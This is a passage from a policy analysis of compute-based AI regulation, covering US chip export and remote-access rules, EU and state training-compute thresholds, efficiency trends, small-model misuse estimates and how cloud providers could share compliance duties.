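Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing by 16 gives its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, about 990 trillion operations a second. Training never runs at peak speed, so the table shows how long five users would need to reach each threshold at 40% of peak. The hyperscaler is a company that runs enormous data centres, such as Microsoft or Google, and the hobbyist has an RTX 4090, a fast Nvidia gaming card.

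| User | Combined TPP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, one gaming card | 5,300 | 24 years | 2,400 years | 24,000 years |
| University lab, 64 H100s | 1.0 million | 46 days | 13 years | 125 years |
| Start-up, 1,000 rented H100s | 15.8 million | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| Malaysian cloud firm, 5,000 H100s | 79 million | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
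| US hyperscaler, 100,000 H100s | 1.58 billion | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, one of 10^25 costs $14 million and one of 10^26 costs $140 million. The EU's lower threshold is therefore the only one a small actor is likely to cross. The state laws' revenue test makes little difference to hobbyists or ordinary start-ups, because the compute threshold already excludes them. It mainly helps companies that can spend $140 million on one training run but don't yet have much revenue.

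A university lab could cross the EU's lower threshold in under seven weeks. The act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a lab that releases its model for general use may lose that exemption. Even if it used an open-source licence, it would have to write a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. That might take someone a few days, which is a burden for a lab with no compliance staff but a small one compared with the training run.

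### Renting chips to Chinese companies

US export rules originally covered buying chips but not renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s without a licence could therefore rent them in another country. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, is suspected of selling such access.

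The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and its stated aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

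The rule still controls the movement of chips, rather than rental contracts as such. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, must have a licence if they know two things about where the chips are going:

- The chips are for use in a data centre that provides computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
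- The amount of computing power it provides to them exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach it. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese customer could therefore stay below the export threshold and still train a model that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk.

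In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. The bureau also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several features that make the rule hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by spreading its Chinese customers across them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. It covers foreign-made servers that contain controlled American chips, however small the chips' share of the server's value.

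A data centre already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue the service. Officials will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about whether past arrangements were legal "contestable". Some operators may therefore be exposed to enforcement over rentals they had good reason to think were lawful.

Most small operators fall below the threshold for this part of the rule. At $30,000 a chip, 760 H100s cost about $23 million, excluding buildings and power. But if all of a data centre's Chinese customers count towards one total, as Morrison Foerster's description suggests, 95 customers with eight H100s each would reach 760 chips. An operator with many small Chinese customers would then have to keep a running total and might find it easier to turn new ones away.

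The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The bureau says these don't pose the same national security threat. Large Chinese internet companies probably benefit most, since few small firms need hundreds of H100s to recommend products. A Chinese start-up that wants the same number of chips to train a medical model gets no exemption.

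### Licences for five countries

The part of the rule that matters more to small buyers has no threshold. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The commerce secretary can add more countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia.

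The smuggling cases involving Malaysia and Thailand suggest that the worry about diversion has some basis. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point", although he also credited Malaysian officials with tightening their own controls. He proposed helping Malaysia screen the ownership of new data-centre companies and testing software that detects a chip's location. Both measures would have been narrower than requiring a licence for every local buyer, but they would have taken time to set up and depended on Malaysia's cooperation.

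Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the chip supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, and the first cycle began on 1 December, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

This exemption depends on nationality, not size. A five-person American start-up can put eight H100s in a Singapore data centre without a licence, while Singapore's largest bank needs one. The start-up's advantage may be smaller in practice, because its supplier has to file the reports. A supplier that already reports sales to Microsoft can add another line with little extra work, but a small reseller with one exempt customer has to set up a reporting process just for that customer.

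There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because American courts can more easily reach a company based in the United States and officials can inspect its records. But a company's location is an imperfect predictor of whether it will divert chips, since prosecutors have charged the owners of several small American companies with smuggling them.

The rule also affects small chip designers. Factories presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A designer headquartered in such a country can be affected even if it works elsewhere. A Singaporean start-up with one chip design would probably face a delay at the factory or a refusal to make the chip.

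### The small-quantity exception

The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some advanced closed models. According to Gayed, it would have left close American allies largely free to buy chips and capped sales to more than 120 other countries.

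It also had a licence exception for small purchases, called Low Processing Performance. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it, the exception allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to any one buyer. In H100s, that is

26,900,000 / 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips a year

The November rule removes this exception, according to Gayed. Morrison Foerster also report that the rule removes "a number of license exceptions" but keeps one for companies that develop or manufacture chips.

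A university in Brazil that wants 64 H100s would have used less than 4% of the old allowance. Its supplier now needs a licence. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold doesn't remove that requirement, because it applies to the computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies, not to the number of chips a buyer may import.

In most of the world, the repeal also removed the licence requirement that made the exception necessary, so the loss is smaller than it looks. Even in Brazil, the exception had little practical effect, because the bureau announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A Brazilian university without Chinese ownership could therefore buy chips without a licence until November 2026. The exception might not have suited the smallest buyers anyway, since a lab that wants eight chips usually buys them from a distributor. According to PolicyRisk's *Government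 Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, sales through distributors didn't qualify, and the buyer had to certify the purchase in advance.

Still, the bureau could have written a similar exception for the five countries. A smuggler might have abused it by splitting a large order among front companies, but an allowance of 64 or 100 chips for established universities would have been much harder to abuse than one of 1,700 for any buyer.

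The rule took effect immediately, with 60 days for comments afterwards. As with its earlier chip rules, the bureau did not have to analyse the effect on small American firms. Such an analysis would not have covered foreign universities anyway.

The eighteen months before the repeal were also confusing, because the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the published regulations but the bureau had said it wouldn't enforce it. A decision by the Government Accountability Office added to the confusion, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and the bureau then issued guidance on which older licence requirements still applied to Chinese-owned buyers. A large exporter's lawyers would have followed all this, but a small exporter who read only the regulations could easily have got the wrong answer.

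The rules also change often, so those they cover have to keep relearning them. In 2023, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, relayed press reports that updates were likely at least once a year.

### Gaming cards

The chip rules are looser for gaming cards than for data-centre chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) controls a chip not designed or marketed for data centres only if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. For data-centre chips, the controls can start at a TPP of 1,600 if the chip's performance is high for its area.

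Most gaming cards are well below 4,800. The RTX 4090 is slightly above it, since it performs about 660 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

660 × 8 ≈ 5,300

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version for China that falls just under the threshold. The 2023 rules also created a licence exception for the faster gaming cards, under which an exporter must notify the bureau before shipping them to China.

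These rules don't affect someone in Ohio who buys the card to play games or train a small model at home. They can apply if that person later sells the card to a buyer in China through an online auction, because the seller is then an exporter. Few hobbyists would think to check whether the rules apply, though no smuggling prosecution so far has involved a case like this. Chinese gamers bear most of the remaining burden, because they must use a slower card or pay more for a smuggled one.

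### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule, which would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. No final rule appears to have followed, so American cloud companies have no general know-your-customer duty of this kind.

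The proposal had no minimum purchase, so a foreign student renting one small server would have gone through the same identity check as a company renting thousands of chips. Cloud companies would also have had to ask Americans for information to establish which customers were foreign. The proposal offered an exemption to providers with an approved programme for preventing abuse, but large companies could have set up such a programme more easily than small ones.

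Chip licences have since introduced narrower checks. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for exporting some advanced chips to China. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list any remote users located in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Together with the due diligence required under the November rule, these conditions mean that many cloud customers outside the United States will have to explain who owns them, even though the general proposal was not adopted.

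### Five users under the rules

The table separates what the law requires of each user from what others may pass on to them.

| User | Direct duties | Costs passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one gaming card | None at home; export rules apply to selling a fast card abroad | Almost none |
| University lab with 64 H100s | Light EU duties if it releases a large enough model | Little in the US or EU; delay or refusal in the five countries |
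| Start-up renting 1,000 H100s | EU duties if it sells a large enough model there | Questions about ownership; possible loss of access if its parent is Chinese |
| Malaysian cloud firm with 5,000 H100s | Customer checks; a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth | Delay or refusal when it orders more chips |
| US hyperscaler | Customer checks and the same licence for its overseas data centres; the full developer laws if it trains the largest models | Little, because it is exempt from the five-country licences |

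The start-up's position depends mostly on who owns it. If it is American and rents chips in Texas, the November rule appears not to apply, because no chips go abroad. If it has a Chinese parent and rents 1,000 H100s in Japan, this one customer puts the data centre over the threshold. The legal duty would still fall on the data centre or its supplier, but the start-up would lose access to the chips if the licence didn't arrive.

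An Indian start-up with a few Chinese investors has no Chinese headquarters or parent, so a data centre needs no licence to serve it, but the data centre may want documents to prove that. Suppose the check costs the data centre $2,000. That is 0.01% of the annual bill for a customer renting 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each (about $17.5 million), but 17% of the bill for a customer renting eight for a month (about $11,700). The data centre would probably do a cheaper check on the small customer, or decline the order if anything looked unusual.

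The Malaysian firm has more to lose from delay than from paperwork. Suppose a licence for another 1,000 H100s takes three months, and the firm would have rented them out 70% of the time at $2 an hour. It forgoes

1,000 × $2 × 2,190 hours × 0.7 ≈ $3.1 million

in revenue, although it also puts off paying for the chips. Customers who need capacity immediately may go elsewhere and not return.

A hyperscaler with a data centre in the same city doesn't have this problem. It has more direct duties than anyone else in the table, including the safety frameworks and incident reports that state laws require if it trains the largest models, but these duties cost little relative to its revenue. It can also import chips for its Malaysian data centre without waiting for a licence. Gayed welcomes this exemption as an advantage for American companies over foreign competitors, and it does seem to be one.

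Malaysian start-ups and universities can still rent from the hyperscaler, so they lose less access than the licence requirement suggests. But they have fewer suppliers to choose from, and prices may rise if local cloud firms can't expand. The Malaysian cloud firm probably bears the heaviest burden of the five, because it lacks both the hyperscaler's exemption and the hobbyist's freedom from licences. With perhaps $150 million worth of chips, though, it is too large to be a small actor by most definitions.

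## Can a size threshold spare small actors without missing the danger?

A high threshold on training compute spares almost every small actor today, but it already misses some harmful uses of AI and will probably miss more as training becomes more efficient. Lowering it enough to cover those uses would bring university labs under rules meant for the largest companies. Lawmakers can also measure size by a company's revenue or spending, which protects start-ups more reliably but exempts any small firm that builds a dangerous model.

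### Why lawmakers count operations

In September 2024, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice on governing advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), set out principles rather than a draft law. SB 53 later followed the report's general approach, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

Lawmakers care about risk but can't measure it directly, so a threshold has to use a stand-in. Bommasani and colleagues judge a stand-in by how early a developer knows the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does fairly well on each count. Developers estimate it before they start, because they have to budget for the chips. There are accepted methods for calculating it, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm it. Test results exist only once there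 is a model to test, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until it is released. Both measures come too late for a duty that applies during training, such as keeping records of the training data.

A high compute threshold also puts very little burden on the people it exempts. A hobbyist whose gaming card would need 24,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP can tell without a lawyer that the rule doesn't apply.

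Even so, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". The amount of compute doesn't show how widely people will use a model or for what. Image and text models need very different amounts. Developers increasingly spend compute on running a model for longer instead of on training it. They also train small models on the output of large ones, which makes it unclear whose compute to count. The group would use compute only as an easy first filter to identify developers who may need a closer look. It received more than 60 responses to a draft. Respondents who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether they were worth having, but all accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws.

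### What 10^26 operations will buy in three years

One of those flaws is that a fixed number of operations buys more capability every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much more. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score *C* for each model, and assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

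*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families, each trained by a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

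If that rate lasts for three years, a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP will take

10^26 / 6^3 = 10^26 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

A university lab with 64 H100s could do that in about seven months. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $650,000, which is expensive for a lab but not impossible. The United States first set a reporting threshold at 10^26 three years ago, so the calculation also applies to the present.

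The factor of six is very uncertain, though. The three families gave rates from 1 (no improvement) to 50, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family behind the highest figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal after three years:

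| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 64 H100s | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 125 years | $140 million |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 16 years | $18 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 years | $5.2 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 7 months | $650,000 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | 9 hours | $1,100 |

At a rate of 3, the lab is still well out of range. At 6 it isn't.

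The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this, and they suggest that gains might come faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, small labs benefit less than the table implies. The calculation further assumes that the lab can use the best methods available. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, and a lab one year behind needs six times the compute, which would take about three and a half years on its 64 chips.

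Falling hardware prices have the opposite effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the annual improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times. At that rate, the $650,000 would fall to roughly $300,000 in three years.

### Leading models under the threshold

Large developers can already train some of their best models with less than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, discussed how AI companies might agree on limits to their own progress. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported.

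The word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models used more, and a developer is covered if even one of its models is above the threshold, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic is exempt from the state laws. But any duty that applies model by model could miss a leading model just because its developer trained it efficiently.

The disclosure also shows how little can be learned about a company from one training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. A run of 10^26 operations, at $140 million, would be 1.4% of that.

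Some readers drew a more worrying conclusion. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, called the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied there that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov's point seems right. A small actor also wouldn't have $140 million to spend or Anthropic's methods. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that 10^26 is becoming a poor marker of the frontier, but much weaker evidence that small developers have reached it.

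### Harm from small models

Some harmful uses need so little compute that no threshold could catch them without also catching ordinary work. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, examined a real or typical case of each of four such uses. Puri estimated the compute an attacker would need to carry out each one with freely available models of under 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

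- Phishing: a campaign of emails to about 1,000 employees over two weeks, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- Disinformation: a network of fake accounts on the scale of the Brexit botnet, in which 13,000 accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks.
- Sexual extortion: about 100,000 fake nude images, modelled on the DeepNude app of 2019.
- Voice fraud: a phone call in which software listens, composes a reply and speaks it in a cloned voice within a second or two.

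Puri ran text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, and measured how much computation each task took. Puri then simulated campaigns, varying the number of messages, the size of the model and other details, and widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for omitted steps and more efficient methods. For every campaign, a single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the range, and ten V100s could handle more than the upper estimate. US export rules controlled neither the V100 nor the Apple chip, and an attacker could buy ten second-hand V100s for a few thousand dollars.

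Lowering the threshold is the obvious response, so Puri also estimated how much compute five ordinary uses of AI require. The table compares these estimates with figures for two of the harmful campaigns. The campaign figures come from applying a standard rule, two operations per parameter for each word fragment, to Puri's ranges for message length and model size.

| Activity | Amount | Operations |
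|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign | 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 10^15 to 8 × 10^17 |
| Disinformation botnet | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Call-centre transcription | 20 seats for 8 hours | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening company email for phishing | 1,000 staff for 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Object recognition in a self-driving car | 4 hours of driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting protein structures | 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
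| Training a system to recommend products or adverts | One training run | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Puri concludes that all the ordinary uses need more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. That looks too strong, since on these figures the call centre needs less than either campaign in the table. But the argument only requires the ranges to overlap, and they clearly do. A limit of 10^17 operations, which a hobbyist's gaming card would reach in about 13 minutes, would let the smaller campaigns through and still catch the protein research.

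There is a further problem with lowering the thresholds in current laws, which is that they count the operations used to train a model. Puri's attackers run models that someone else has already trained, so they would stay exempt however low the training threshold went. A lower threshold could reach only the developers of such models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion fragments needs

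6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

The lab with 64 H100s could do that in 19 days for about $60,000 at rental prices. Any threshold low enough to cover such a model would therefore also cover much ordinary university research, and it would not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

Puri's simulations show that small models can produce 65,000 posts cheaply, but not that the posts would persuade anybody. Puri also accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for all four campaigns. But small models are improving quickly. Puri analyzed test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one level of performance fell about tenfold in a year. Some developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the true improvement may be smaller.

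These harms also differ from the catastrophes that the 10^26 threshold is meant to address. Fraud and fake images hurt many people, but police and banks can respond to each case, and fraud laws apply whatever software the criminal used. Puri doesn't argue for abandoning compute controls, because they can still limit harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. The findings are a strong argument against extending a compute threshold to cover small-scale crime, but only a weak one against using it for large models.

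### Registering clusters of more than 16 chips

A few proposals would deliberately set the threshold very low. Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would require registration of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 253,000 and cost roughly $480,000 at $30,000 per chip.

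A hobbyist's single gaming card is equivalent to about a third of an H100, far below the limit. The university lab with 64 H100s would be four times over it. If officials converted newer chips by their TPP, a server with eight B200s would count as about 18 H100s, so a department could cross the limit by buying one machine. Many university AI groups and small start-ups with their own hardware would have to register, along with every commercial data centre that rents out AI chips in any quantity.

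The main argument for starting so low is that a given capability needs less hardware as training becomes more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the beginning. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 2 × 10^23 operations. By the sixfold estimate, they would need a little over two years to reproduce what took 10^26 operations three years earlier. A low limit also makes it harder to hide a large project by dividing it among many small sites. The DEA cut its iodine threshold to zero because of the same kind of evasion.

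Whether that justifies registering university labs depends on whether a capability stays dangerous after it stops being new. In computer security it may not, because defenders with better models can find and fix the flaws that an older model could exploit. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so well-funded defenders should stay ahead of a lab with 64 chips. With biological weapons, though, an old capability could still be dangerous when new actors acquire it, because, as Puri notes, designing a pathogen with AI may be much easier than making and distributing a vaccine. The case for a low limit is stronger still for someone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, since one hidden project might be enough to cause it.

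Registration by itself would be a light burden. If it took forty hours of work at $50 an hour, it would cost $2,000, or about 0.4% of the price of the smallest registered cluster. The heavier burdens would come from whatever followed registration, such as inspections, limits on what researchers may train, or a requirement to move the chips to a monitored site.

### Cost, revenue or the whole company

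Lawmakers can also base a threshold on training cost instead of the number of computing operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that training-cost thresholds are unworkable and that compute thresholds are little better.

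Their best argument is that several companies often contribute to one model. If one developer spends $40 million on the initial training and another spends $10 million refining the result, it's unclear whether the second developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million. They also describe a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made by training one of Meta's models further on examples generated by a model of its own. The final step probably cost under $1,000, but a count that included all of both companies' related research would come to something like $1 billion. Regulators who count everything could class a start-up that adapts a free model with the largest developers, but a rule that counts only the last step would cover almost no models.

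Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. If they are right, the lab that could repeat an older capability for $650,000 might need a total of $6.5 million. Small labs would then look less threatening than the efficiency calculation suggests.

Their case against compute thresholds is less convincing. They warn that such limits quickly become outdated and will soon catch start-ups, citing a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Most commercial models now exceed that size. But that proposal limited model size rather than compute, and set the limit very low. If chips keep getting cheaper by a factor of 1.3 a year, the cost of 10^26 operations will take almost nine years to fall from $140 million to $14 million, so few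 start-ups will cross that threshold by accident.

Appenzeller and Perault would exempt companies by revenue instead. A firm with large sales can afford lawyers, and accountants already measure revenue. This is a sensible way to protect small firms from compliance costs, and it avoids arguments about who trained what. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million limit for catching too many start-ups, and point to a Texas proposal with a $100 billion limit and a bill in Congress with a $550 billion limit as possible templates. But limits that high would exempt nearly every specialist AI company, including some of the most advanced.

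Andreessen Horowitz makes money when the start-ups it invests in grow. This helps explain why the essay says a lot about which companies can bear a burden and very little about which ones could cause harm, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no sales could rent enough chips for about 7 × 10^26 operations. A revenue test would exempt it until it had customers, which might be well after it had trained a dangerous model. The test would also exempt a developer that gives its models away.

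Bommasani and colleagues make the same objection to any test based only on company size. They cite DeepSeek as a small organisation with a hugely influential model, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also have fairly few employees. A size test can also wrongly catch a huge retailer or bank that is only experimenting with AI.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a combined test that addresses some of these problems. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The bank would stay exempt because only AI revenue and AI research spending count. The start-up with no sales would be covered once its research spending passed the limit. The test would currently apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, according to The Next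 Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The combined test still exempts growing companies. Anthropic's models were already among the best available in 2023, but it would probably have been exempt that year, when it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure and had far less revenue than it has now. A company that spends $800 million a year on AI research could afford several runs of 10^26 operations and remain below both company limits. Some firms may keep their spending just under $1 billion, as French firms stop at 49 employees, though a company racing to build the best model has a strong reason not to.

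| Test | When a developer knows the result | Small actors it could catch | Danger it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | University labs, if officials lower the limit as efficiency improves | Efficient training; misuse of finished small models |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Start-ups that adapt an expensive model, if earlier costs count | Cheap adaptations of powerful models, if earlier costs don't count |
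| Revenue | After sales begin | Hardly any, if the limit is high | Well-funded firms without sales; models given away free |
| Compute plus AI revenue or research spending | Usually before training | Hardly any | Efficient developers below both company limits |

Of these, the combined test seems to protect small actors best, and it misses less than revenue alone. But none of the four tests handles a small developer with unusually good methods well. Reliably identifying that developer would require examining the model itself. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, would not be enough. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability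 index, according to Radar Digital. Direct tests of dangerous capabilities would be more informative, but a developer gets the results only after paying for the training, and someone must also pay for the tests.

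## Which design choices would make compute governance proportionate?

Compute governance, the use of controls on computing power to manage AI risks, would probably be most proportionate if chipmakers and large cloud companies did most of the checking and small buyers needed no licence up to a set allowance. This design has two serious weaknesses. Suppliers may refuse honest customers whose business doesn't justify the work of checking them, and smugglers can split a large order into many small ones. Graded duties, standard licences, location checks and careful penalties can reduce both problems, but they have drawbacks too.

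### Put duties on chipmakers and large clouds

Few companies sell advanced AI chips or rent them out in large numbers, so governments can reach most users through these companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests four roles for cloud companies. They would protect customers' models from theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify customers' identities and some of their claims, and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work. Airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and banks must watch for money laundering.

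Cloud companies already hold much of the data they would need, because they use it for billing. Take a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days. Even with every chip running at peak speed throughout, it can perform at most

1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

The customer therefore can't have trained a model above the EU's 10^25 threshold on those chips alone. The cloud company can confirm this from the invoice, without looking at any code or data.

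A cloud company can find very large jobs from its invoices, but it is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. If the 5% error rate applied to every kind of job, the company would wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 ordinary jobs. It would do better to run the software only on the very large ones.

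According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can't verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Confidential computing may eventually help by running a program in a sealed part of the chip, which can then produce signed evidence about the program. But as of April 2026, Ansari judged the technology not ready for clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips.

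The history of drug precursors supports placing duties on upstream suppliers, since the 1995 action against two wholesale suppliers cut methamphetamine use, while retail limits had no detectable effect. But upstream duties can also go wrong, as when a distributor stopped supplying Polar Pure with iodine.

Upstream duties also concentrate power. Some of the largest cloud companies develop their own AI models, so they would be checking, and possibly cutting off, their competitors. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their scheme covers only clouds that can host the largest AI projects and customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. That argument is good while the scope stays this narrow, but it would be much less convincing if governments lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient training.

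Privacy is easier to protect, at least in principle. A cloud company could record only identities and total chip-hours, delete those records after a few years, and require a court order before handing over anything more.

Suppliers' refusals to serve small customers are the hardest problem. Governments could make these customers less risky to serve by promising not to penalise a supplier that has carried out a specified check in good faith. They could also require written reasons for a refusal and let customers appeal to somebody other than the supplier.

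### Exempt small quantities, and add them up

An exemption for compute should depend on quantity, as the repealed US exception for about 1,700 H100s a year did, rather than on the number of employees. Even a smaller allowance of 100 H100s would cover a university lab with 64.

By itself, the allowance would hardly slow down a smuggler, who could easily get around it by splitting orders. Collecting 760 H100s would take eight front companies, each buying 100 chips or fewer. If each company cost $5,000 to set up, the total would be $40,000, or less than 0.2% of the chips' price of about $23 million.

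Random inspections would help a good deal more. If officials visit a fraction *p* of exempt buyers, the chance that they visit at least one of *n* front companies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each buyer has a one in five chance of being inspected, someone who splits a purchase among eight front companies has an 83% chance of at least one visit, while an honest lab has only a 20% chance. Inspections on this scale were never realistic for cold medicine or iodine, but relatively few buyers spend the almost $2 million that 64 H100s cost.

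The rule would also have to add up purchases from different suppliers and by companies with the same owner. Counting the chips in each building would not be enough, because developers can split training across sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

Rented compute raises a similar problem. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a threshold, which they could do without seeing the customer's data or code. However, if a customer split its work equally among four clouds, each would see only a quarter of the total. Detecting this would require a shared record of who rents AI chips, which hackers or a hostile government could misuse. Recording only customers who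 already use a substantial amount at one cloud would keep most small users out of that record.

### Replace one cliff with a few steps
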